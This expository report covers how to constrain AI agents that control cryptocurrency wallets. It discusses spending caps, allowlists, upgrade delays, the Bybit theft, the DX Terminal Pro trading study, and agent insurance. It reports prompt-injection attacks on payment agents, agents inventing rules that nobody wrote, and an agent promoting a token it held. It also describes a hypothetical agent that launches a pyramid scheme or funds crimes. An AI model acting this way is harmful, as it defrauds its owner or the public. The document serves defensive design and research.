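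Checking the sender doesn't help when the owner asks the agent to process a false invoice, because the request comes from the owner. Kodathala tested this kind of attack on two models with simulated banking tasks, where the server relied on an allowlist of payees. The server blocked all seven requests that served the attacker, but none of the attacks had succeeded without it either. The allowlist also refused a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the server reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%.

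Kodathala recommends keeping passwords and keys on the server, and using them only for requests the server has approved, so that an agent cannot bypass it. For an agent account, the server would hold the agent key. A thief who broke into the server could use that key, but the contract would still enforce the budget and the allowlist.

### Coinbase's Agent Controls

Coinbase for Agents lets an AI agent trade in a customer's Coinbase account. The Paypers describes three limits that customers can set:

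- a maximum size for each trade, in dollars,
- a limit on the total volume of trades in 24 hours, and
- an auto-stop, which halts trading when a portfolio has lost more than a chosen percentage.

A planned fourth control will restrict which kinds of product the agent may trade. Suppose the business gives an agent a portfolio worth $2,000 and sets limits of $100 per trade, $500 in 24 hours and a maximum loss of 5%. The agent can make five trades of $100 in 24 hours, and it must stop once the portfolio falls below $1,900. After that, only the user can turn trading back on.

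Coinbase checks these limits on its own servers, and the customer changes them through an account with a password and two-factor authentication. The agent can't change its own permissions unless it can use the browser or phone where the customer is logged in.

Coinbase says it values an order when the agent submits it and leaves out fees. A market order, which accepts whatever price is available, can therefore cost more than the limit. If the price rises by 2%, an order estimated at $100 costs $102 plus the fee. The agent can prevent this by stating the exact sum to spend. Coinbase refuses an order it can't value if a limit applies.

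The spending limits also don't apply to closing a position, converting between assets or transferring between the customer's portfolios, so the volume limit doesn't cap the cost of repeated conversions. Coinbase's launch announcement describes an isolated portfolio for the agent, with no access to the customer's other holdings. An owner who wants that separation would need to approve the agent for that portfolio only.

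These limits require little trust beyond what customers already give an exchange. Coinbase holds the assets, so a dishonest employee or a thief with control of its systems could take them whatever limits the agent had, and a contract could not protect them. Coinbase tells customers that they bear the risk of their agents' transactions, so the limits do not come with a promise of compensation.

### What a blockchain adds

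A company's server can enforce a trade cap, but in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Hui Gong of University College London argues that spending caps, approved payees, permitted assets, time windows and the right to revoke a key belong close to the wallet. Gong would keep decisions that need judgement outside it, such as what the owner meant by an instruction, whether a permitted payee is also a suitable one, and when to ask a person. For the business, the contract would check that the payee is one of the two suppliers, and other software would compare the invoice with the order. Gong acknowledges that rules on a blockchain can be rigid, expensive and too public. Anyone could read the suppliers' addresses and the daily budget from the business's contract.

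Researchers at the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a university research group, are more sceptical of the industry's claims. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) argue that a wallet lets an agent pay without human approval but does not make it independent, and that centralised financial services can offer the same automation. They add that a blockchain record can establish that a transaction took place but not that the reasoning behind it was sound. Similarly, storing an agent's description of itself permanently in a registry doesn't make the description true. They ask the industry to show with figures that cryptocurrency serves agents better than centralised payments do, since so far it has mostly shown that agents can pay with cryptocurrency.

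None of this is an argument against putting limits in contracts. Allen and colleagues call spending caps and rate limits on a blockchain "a natural fit", because an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done damage, and nobody can reverse its payments. Gong accepts that a blockchain does not solve prompt injection, faulty models or poor governance. Both therefore agree that a contract can restrain an agent without making it trustworthy.

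The papers differ more on how useful blockchain payments would be. Part of the need for a contract comes from the blockchain itself. A payment company can suspend an agent and sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment, so an owner who can pay suppliers through one may not need an agent account. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that such access could create serious new kinds of harm. *SoK* is more favourable and calls blockchains a natural foundation for payments between agents that don't trust each other, though it considers the security problems unsolved. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) limits the benefit to selected functions, such as recording identities and credentials.

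For an owner who already keeps money in stablecoins, the advantage of a contract is that they can read the rules before depositing anything, and no company can waive or misapply those rules if nobody else can replace the code. This matters most when the owner has little reason to trust the company that would otherwise run the checks. Neither Gong nor Allen and colleagues tested the same limits both in a contract and on a company's server, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

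Ari Juels, who co-edited the IC3 survey and is chief scientist at the blockchain company Chainlink Labs, describes crypto as a "hard" technology and AI as a "soft" one. In the University of Bern's announcement (2026), he compares combining them naively to "soldering Jell-O", but says that crypto can channel AI into reliable systems if the two are combined well. An agent account does part of this by stopping an unpredictable model from sending a stranger 2,000 USDC, but it can't make the model choose the right supplier for a 120 USDC bill.

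### Powers over the rules

A contract protects the owner from a company only if the company can't rewrite the contract. If the developer of the account can install new code without the owner's consent, the owner has to trust the developer about as much as the operator of a server. The same question arises for everyone else with power over the rules:

| Power | What it can do to the limits | Who should have it |
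|---|---|---|
| Owner's key | Change or remove any of them | The owner |
| Guardian's key | Pause the agent, but not loosen a limit | Someone other than the agent |
| Upgrade key | Replace the code that contains them | The owner, after a delay |
| Installing and removing modules | Remove a spending limit, or accept a new key | The owner, after a delay |
| Delegatecall | Run outside code that can rewrite the account's records | Nobody, except for fixed contracts that the owner has checked |

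One person often has several of these powers. Hauser's result about single controlling keys implies that an owner with full control can always undo the limits, so the agent must not have any power to loosen them.

Changing an account's modules can undermine a limit even if the amount stays the same. If a module enforces the business's budget of 200 USDC a day, anyone allowed to remove modules can remove the budget. If reinstalling the module resets the day's total to zero, anyone allowed to remove and reinstall it can spend another 200 USDC each time. Anyone allowed to install a validator can add one that accepts their own signature as the owner's.

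The power to upgrade an account's code can be just as easy to overlook. BlockSec explains that every Safe account is a proxy, like the USDC contract, and keeps the address of its replaceable code in the first position of its storage, slot 0. Slot 4 holds the number of signatures the account requires. Anyone who can write a new address into slot 0 can replace all the code that checks signatures, and changing slot 4 to 1 would let a single signer act alone.

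A delegatecall lets another contract's code write to the account's own storage, as Cyfrin explains. An agent that is allowed to make delegatecalls to any contract may therefore be able to replace the account's code, even if the account's upgrade function is well protected.

*Proof-Gated Signing* includes a rule that refuses any request that would leave a wallet-owned contract with a different owner. An agent account needs the same protection for its own owner, code and modules.

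### The Bybit theft

Owners can also be deceived into using these powers against themselves. On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether, from a Safe account belonging to the exchange Bybit. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, call it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded. No AI agent played a part, and the account required at least three people to sign. The theft happened in these steps:

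1. The attackers took over a Safe developer's computer and altered the web page where Bybit's staff reviewed transactions.
2. The page showed the signers a legitimate transaction but sent different data to their Ledger devices, which store signing keys. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* attributes this account to Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou.
3. Three people signed.
4. The transaction made the account run the attackers' contract by delegatecall, and that contract wrote a new address into slot 0.
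5. The account now ran the attackers' code, which let them take the money.

The account enforced its rule correctly, because all three signatures were valid. Requiring three people gave less protection than it seemed to, because all three relied on the same altered page. A second approver adds much more protection if they read the transaction with different software on a different computer. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) argues that Bybit could have found the weakness by working through possible attacks in advance, though such weaknesses are easier to see afterwards.

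The same trick would work on the business. A fake page could ask the owner to add a third supplier, while the data they signed would replace the account's code. That would remove the budget, the allowlist and the circuit breaker, and the thief could take all 2,000 USDC. The other 8,000 would be safe unless the owner also signed something for the main account.

### Tightening at once, loosening after a delay

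The contract should apply a stricter limit immediately, but a looser one should require a waiting period, a second person's approval, or both. If the owner raises a budget by mistake, the account may be empty within a minute, whereas lowering it by mistake may mean a bill goes out late.

Suppose a fake web page tricks the owner into signing a change that raises the daily budget to 2,000 USDC and adds a thief's address to the list of suppliers. If the change takes effect immediately, the thief can have the agent send him everything at once. A 48-hour delay keeps the old rules in force and gives the owner or a guardian time to cancel the change. If the owner signs at noon on Monday, the agent can still pay the two original suppliers up to 600 USDC before noon on Wednesday, because the delay overlaps three daily budgets. The contract should publish the pending change, and a monitoring program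 should alert someone who did not sign it.

The contract has to decide which changes count as loosening:

| Change | When it should take effect |
|---|---|
| Lower a budget, remove a supplier or revoke a key | Immediately |
| Raise a budget, add a supplier or extend a key's expiry | After the delay |
| Replace one supplier with another | The removal immediately, the addition after the delay |
| Change a price feed, a module or the account's code | After the delay, because the contract can't judge the effect |
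| Shorten the delay | After the full existing delay |

If a shorter delay took effect at once, a thief could set the delay to zero and then change everything else immediately. Tightening limits can also cause problems. If the owner removes wrapped ether from the list of permitted assets while the account still holds 0.4, the agent can no longer sell it, so removing an asset should only stop the agent from buying it.

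A thief with the owner's key doesn't need to change the rules if that key lets him withdraw the money immediately. The contract can reduce this risk by sending immediate withdrawals only to the business's main account and delaying any change to that address. The main account needs a different key, or the thief can empty it too.

A delay can also postpone an urgent repair. If someone discovers a fault in the code, the owner can pause the agent immediately and install the new version after the 48 hours. If the fault lets an attacker bypass the pause, the owner should withdraw the money instead.

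The power to cancel changes also needs a limit, because a hostile guardian who could cancel their own dismissal could block every new supplier forever. The contract could let the owner dismiss a guardian without the guardian's consent after a seven-day wait. A thief with the owner's key could do the same, but the guardian would have a week to warn the owner.

For a small account, the delay may cost more than it saves. If each wait costs the business 15 USDC in late fees and a bad change would cost it 2,000 USDC, the delay breaks even only if it stops at least one bad change in about every 133 changes. For an owner who changes the rules ten times a year, that is one bad change about every thirteen years. The business can reduce the late fees by paying a new supplier from its main account during the delay.

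An upgrade delay that applied only to an official upgrade function would not have stopped the Bybit theft, because the attackers' code wrote directly to slot 0. The account must also refuse delegatecalls to unapproved contracts, or delay them as long as any other change to its code.

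## Losses that remain possible within the limits

Delays and second approvals can stop a thief from loosening the business's rules, but they don't stop an agent from wasting money on unneeded goods or pointless trades while obeying those rules. Such waste can happen even when every limit works, whereas Lobstar Wilde and Grok's wallet lost money because a limit was missing.

Limits let the owner know roughly the most an agent can lose, but they don't make the agent better at choosing among the actions the rules allow. Suppose two agents trade in identical accounts that stop trading after a loss of 100 USDC. One may earn 40 USDC in a month while the other loses 95, and both could keep trading.

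### DX Terminal Pro

In early 2026, 3,505 agents traded their users' money for 21 days in DX Terminal Pro, a market that a group called DXRG built and ran on the Base network. DXRG's launch announcement (2026) gave 17 March as the end date, and the group published its results in April as *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*.

Each user put ether into a vault, with one vault per wallet. The agents could trade 12 memecoins, tokens with no business behind them that people buy as a joke or a gamble. About every five minutes, DXRG's software sent each agent the market data, its holdings and its owner's instructions, and the agent had to choose one action: buy, sell or observe. Owners could write a strategy, adjust five sliders, withdraw ether the agent hadn't spent, or pause the agent, but they couldn't choose a trade. All the agents used the same language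 model, Qwen3-235B. They traded with more than 5,000 ether, and their trades totaled about $20 million.

The agents had an operator role that could swap tokens but not withdraw money or change settings. Some of the other controls blocked any trade that broke them, while others only shaped the prompt.

| Control | What it covered | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum trade size | 5% to 100% of the available ether, as the owner chose | Hard |
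| Slippage tolerance | 0.10% to 50%, as the owner chose | Hard |
| Permitted tokens and sufficient balance | Every trade | Hard |
| Five sliders, each from 1 to 5 | Trading activity, risk, trade size, holding style and diversification | Prompt only |
| Strategy text | Whatever the owner wrote, with a priority and an expiry | Prompt only |
| Waiting times | For example, about 40 minutes between selling a token and buying it back | Prompt only |

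An owner could easily confuse the slider for trade size with the separate maximum. Agents spent about 2% of their available ether on a trade at the slider's lowest setting and about 95% at its highest. The slider therefore worked as a request to the agent, but only the maximum would have stopped an agent that ignored it. Owners could also set the hard limits so loosely that they gave almost no protection. For example, a slippage tolerance of 50% accepts a trade that delivers half the expected tokens. DXRG lists no hard limit on the number of trades, turnover or total loss.

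According to DXRG, 99.9% of submitted transactions settled, which means that the blockchain carried them out. This figure covers only transactions that had already passed the policy checks. If the model asked to buy a token that wasn't on the list, the software rejected the request before it reached the blockchain and counted it separately. For example, if agents request 1,000 trades, the software rejects 100, and the blockchain carries out 899 of the rest, the settlement rate is 99.9%, although only 89.9% of the requests led to a trade. DXRG doesn't give the number of rejections in the live run. The settlement rate also doesn't measure whether trades were sensible, and would include a token purchase that settled minutes before the price collapsed.

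### Mistakes that a contract cannot detect

DXRG revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks before the launch, testing it on simulated agents and on 3,000 replayed market situations. In one test, agents justified 57% of sell decisions with a rule that nobody had written, such as "Rule A". The share fell to 3% after the developers removed wording that sounded like law, told the model that its earlier decisions were not precedents, and forbade made-up rules and thresholds. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the agents' written reasoning in these tests, so the figures depend on its judgement and on how well the written reasons match the real ones.

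The developers moved a sentence about the trading fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first, and the share of agents' reasoning that mentioned the fee rose from 3% to 74%. Many agents then watched the market and declined to trade because of the fee.

A third mistake came from an unusual market rule. DXRG periodically eliminated the token with the lowest total value and compensated its holders in the leading token. When the token DOGPANTS was about to be eliminated, its price crashed, and agents in the test placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holding on could have paid better. The prompt had described the crash before the compensation. After the developers put the compensation first and explained it, agents in the affected group invested 78.0% of their capital, up from 42.9%.

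All these sales involved a permitted token and could have passed every hard limit. A contract can check what an agent sells and for how much, but not whether "Rule A" exists.

### Losing half the balance to fees

Every swap in DX Terminal Pro cost 2.3%. If an agent swaps its whole balance 30 times and prices don't move, the fraction left is

0.977³⁰ = 0.498

or about half. In the live run, agents at the highest activity setting traded in 16.8% of their turns. With 12 to 15 turns an hour, that is between 2 and 2.5 trades an hour, so an agent trading its whole balance each time could lose half of it in 12 to 15 hours. Smaller trades are much less harmful. If each swap uses a fifth of the balance, 30 swaps leave 87%.

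The slippage limit would not have prevented this loss, because it presumably did not count the fee. Owners could set the tolerance as low as 0.10%, and a check that counted the fee would have blocked every trade at that setting. A turnover cap like the one described for the business's trading would at least have slowed the loss. A 2.3% fee on $20 million of trades comes to about $460,000, or $130 for each vault.

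An agent needed the price to rise by at least 4.8% between buying and selling to make money. DXRG counts a vault as profitable if it ended with more than the owner had put in, after fees. Among 87 owners who never used the chat but actively set the sliders and strategies, 41% made a profit. This was the highest share in any active group, so most owners in every active group did not make a profit. DXRG gives no figure for all the vaults together.

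Owners who gave concrete instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. Owners chose their own style of instruction, so the instructions may not explain the difference. People who write exit conditions may know more about trading, or choose settings that lead to fewer trades. Vaults with mostly Chinese instructions also did better than those with mostly English ones, but DXRG warns that the two groups of owners differed in how active and how specific they were. The 41% figure is based on 87 owners, so chance alone could move it by about ten percentage points either way.

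DXRG designed the market, chose the measurements and wrote the study. The study covers one model in one venue and didn't test attacks on the vaults. The agents read prices, balances and their owners' instructions, but no web pages or messages from strangers, so they had little exposure to prompt injection. The results support the claim that an operator role and hard limits can run for three weeks with thousands of real accounts, but they don't establish that the vaults would have withstood attempted theft. DXRG had warned depositors that the agents "may act unpredictably".

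### When many accounts make the same trade

On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults, or 45%, bought a token called FEET within an hour. The agents couldn't message each other, but they all read the same market data, and each purchase raised the trading volume and momentum that the next agent saw. DXRG also counted 3,878 occasions on which at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes, about 185 a day.

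Limits on each account do little about this, because a position that is small for its owner can be large for the market when a thousand owners hold it. Take a token that trades only in one constant-product pool, which holds 1,000,000 USDC and 1,000,000 tokens. A thousand accounts, each with a position limit of 1,000 USDC, buy up to their limit one after another. The price rises from 1 USDC to 4. Then they all sell. Without fees, the pool ends exactly where it started, but the accounts do not:

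| | First to buy and first to sell | Last to buy and last to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Pays | 1,000 USDC | 1,000 USDC |
| Receives | 999 tokens | 250 tokens |
| Gets back | 3,988 USDC | 250 USDC |

The last account loses 750 USDC without breaking its position limit. A slippage limit of 0.5% would not prevent the loss either, because each purchase raises its own cost by at most about 0.1%. The position limit caps the owner's loss at 1,000 USDC but cannot prevent smaller losses.

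If many accounts had a rule that sells automatically after a 5% loss, each sale would push the price down further and trigger the next. This is another reason to let a circuit breaker block purchases without forcing sales.

Only someone who can see all the accounts can limit their combined trading. An exchange could cap total purchases of a token per hour, and a wallet company could do the same for its own customers. DX Terminal Pro capped the size of each purchase of a new token, but not the total. The cap started at 0.01 ether and ended after 50 minutes. If 1,544 vaults had each bought 0.01 ether's worth at once, more than 15 ether would have gone into the token.

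Herding also weakens the protection an owner gets from dividing money among several agents. Suppose each of five agents has a 10% chance of buying a bad token on a given day. If they choose independently, the chance that all five buy it is 1 in 100,000. If they use the same model and read the same data, it could be close to 1 in 10. Using different models may help less than one would hope. In MEMEbench, a separate test by the developers of DX Terminal Pro, researchers swapped token names but kept the market data the same, and found that models preferred tokens named after animals. Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen showed similar preferences.

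Different instructions probably help more. DXRG found that 92.9% of trades in the live run took place in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling the same token, and attributes this to the agents' different settings, holdings and strategies. That percentage exaggerates the balance because a period with a hundred purchases and one sale still counts. DXRG also can't tell how much of the herding came from the shared model and prompt and how much was ordinary speculation.

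### Harm to people other than the owner

The losses described so far fall on people who chose to fund an agent. An agent can also harm people who never agreed to anything, and the owner's budget wasn't designed to protect them. Marino and Juels imagine an agent that is told to increase its cryptocurrency holdings and does so by launching a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Setting up the contract costs little more than a network fee, and money then flows into the account, so the agent never reaches a payment cap of 200 USDC a day.

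They argue that cryptocurrency adds three dangers to those of an agent with an ordinary bank account:

- Autonomy: no bank can stop the agent's payments, and a fraudulent contract can go on attracting victims after its creator has stopped.
- Anonymity: an address has no name attached, so investigators may be unable to find the agent responsible, or even to tell that an agent was involved.
- Automaticity: a smart contract can pay a stranger as soon as he meets its conditions. An agent could therefore recruit criminals who would otherwise worry about not being paid, for instance by offering a reward for a cyberattack.

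Marino and Juels's argument is strongest for ether and for contracts that nobody can alter, but it goes too far for other assets and contracts. They write that accounts can never be frozen, but they also point out that the issuers of major stablecoins can freeze funds. Developers can replace the code of many contracts through a proxy. The paper contains no experiment, and its pyramid scheme example is hypothetical.

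Terminal of Truths, a real AI agent, promoted a token called GOAT that its wallet held, and the holding came to be worth more than $1 million. The case doesn't establish that anyone was harmed, but it shows how an agent can influence what other people do with their money by posting messages, without making a payment that a contract could check.

A recipient allowlist can prevent some of these harms. The business's agent can pay only two suppliers, so it can't use the account to pay a bribe, buy stolen passwords or fund a reward for a crime. If the account also refuses to create contracts or call unlisted ones, the agent can't launch a pyramid scheme from it.

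A list of approved recipients restricts whom the agent can pay, but not what it does with what it buys. An agent allowed to pay a cloud-computing company can rent computers to run its owner's website or to attack someone else's. An agent allowed to trade on one exchange can push up a price there at other traders' expense. The list also applies only to the user's account. Anyone can create a new wallet for free, and if the agent's software lets it do so, the agent can collect money there without any limits.

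More fundamentally, the owner writes the list of allowed addresses. An owner who wants to pay a criminal can add his address, and one who profits from a fraud has no reason to stop it, so someone else would have to impose limits meant to protect the public. Marino and Juels suggest that stablecoin issuers could demand proof of human approval, such as a fingerprint or face scan, for payments that look abnormal, though they concede that an agent might talk a person into approving a payment without thinking. They also recommend spending limits, monitoring of known agents' accounts, tests of an agent's behaviour before it gets a wallet, and a way to switch off contracts that agents create.

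### Insurance against broken promises

An owner who accepts the remaining risk may still want someone else to pay for part of it. In October 2026, Hua and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed verifiable agent insurance, in which the company that provides an agent sets money aside and loses some of it if the agent breaks a promise. For the business it could work like this:

1. The provider promises that the agent will pay only the two suppliers. It records the rule and a fixed payout, say 500 USDC, in an escrow contract on a blockchain and deposits at least that much.
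2. While the agent works, the provider's software records each use of a tool and each approval from the user. After every record, it signs a hash of the log so far and sends it to the business, which can then detect any later change to those records.
3. If the business discovers a payment to a stranger, it files a claim and puts down a bond.
4. The provider has three days to send the log to an independent verifier, which compares it with the signed hashes and checks whether the agent broke the rule.
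5. If it did, the contract pays the business 500 USDC and returns the bond. If it did not, the provider keeps the bond.

The business also wins if the log is missing or doesn't match the hashes, so the provider can't escape a claim by deleting the evidence. The rule is a function φ(T; θ) of the log T and the settings θ, which here are the two suppliers' addresses. The same log and settings always give the same verdict. A customer can collect only once for each promise in a session.

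The payout is 500 USDC whether the agent sent the stranger 20 USDC or 2,000, so it may bear little relation to the business's loss. The reserve can also run out. If a provider has deposited 5,000 USDC and one fault affects a hundred customers on the same day, the first ten to file get paid and the others must wait for the provider to add money. Agents that share a model tend to make the same mistakes, which makes such a day more likely than if they failed independently. Hua and colleagues also point out that a provider could make its own agent misbehave in sessions it controls and claim the reserve back before its customers do. Everyone could see that the reserve was empty, but only after the provider had taken the money.

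To measure how many violations the system would catch, the researchers applied it to records from three existing tests of agents:

| Test | Runs with a violation | Caught from ordinary records | Caught from more detailed records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (prompt injection) | 427 | 399 (93%) | Not tested |
| τ³-bench (customer service) | 274 | 49 (18%) | 164 (60%) |
| ClawsBench (office tasks) | 8 | 3 | 3 |
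| Total | 709 | 451 (64%) | 566 (80%), counting AgentDojo as before |

Much of the total comes from AgentDojo, where the researchers could write promises to fit the known attacks. One promise forbade messages containing the exact phishing link from an attack. A provider would have to write its promises before seeing the attack. The customer-service results are probably closer to what a new customer could expect. Most misses there occurred because the user had given or refused permission in ordinary conversation, which a program can't check reliably. With the more detailed records, the system also raised a false alarm in 22 of 298 runs without a violation. In actual use, each false alarm could have cost the provider a payout.

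The scheme depends on the provider installing the recording software honestly and on the verifier being independent and correct. In a test of the whole process with 16 claims on Base, recording a session cost less than one cent.

For an agent account, this insurance covers rather different losses from those in DX Terminal Pro. If the contract already refuses payments to strangers, a promise not to make them adds little. Insurance is more useful for rules that depend on information outside the blockchain, such as whether the owner approved an invoice before the agent paid it. It pays nothing for a legitimate trade that loses money, because the agent has broken no promise. The owner would do better to have the contract enforce a limit of, for example, ten trades a day than to rely on a provider's promise to keep to it.

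### MetaMask's loss cover

MetaMask already offers cover for its own wallets. In *Architecture*, part of its Agent Wallet documentation, MetaMask promises protection of up to $10,000 a month for transactions that its checks mark as safe. For eligibility and terms, the document refers readers to Transaction Shield, a subscription that costs $9.99 a month or $99 a year.

MetaMask's *How to protect your transactions with Transaction Shield* says that a transaction is eligible for cover only if it takes place in the company's browser extension. Agent Wallet is a separate program that an agent operates through typed commands, and the help page doesn't list it. MetaMask may not have updated the page, but an owner should get written confirmation before relying on the cover.

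The *MetaMask Transaction Shield Limited Supplemental Terms of Use* (November 2025) from Consensys, the company behind MetaMask, state that Transaction Shield is not insurance. Consensys pays only if the wallet showed the user that a transaction was covered and gave no warning, and the user then lost assets in it. The terms don't explain how that condition applies when an agent submits a transaction and no person looks at a screen.

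The exclusions rule out most of the losses in this section:

| Loss | Does the cover apply? |
|---|---|
| The agent pays half the balance in trading fees | No, this is a purely economic loss |
| It buys a token whose price then falls | No, for the same reason |
| A thief exploits a fault in the exchange's contract | No |
| Someone steals the key through phishing or malware | No |
| The agent pays the wrong person directly | No, the help page excludes payments between individuals |
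| A malicious website takes tokens in a transaction that the wallet had marked as covered | Yes, if the other conditions are met |

The cover is also limited to 100 transactions a month. An agent that made two trades an hour, like the most active ones in DX Terminal Pro, would reach that limit in just over two days. The owner has to file a claim within 21 days of the transaction. MetaMask decides how much the loss was worth and pays in its own stablecoin, mUSD.

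The subscription's price also matters for an account as small as the business's. It costs $99 a year to cover a balance of 2,000 USDC, so it pays for itself only if the business would otherwise lose the whole balance, in a way the terms cover, more than about once every twenty years.
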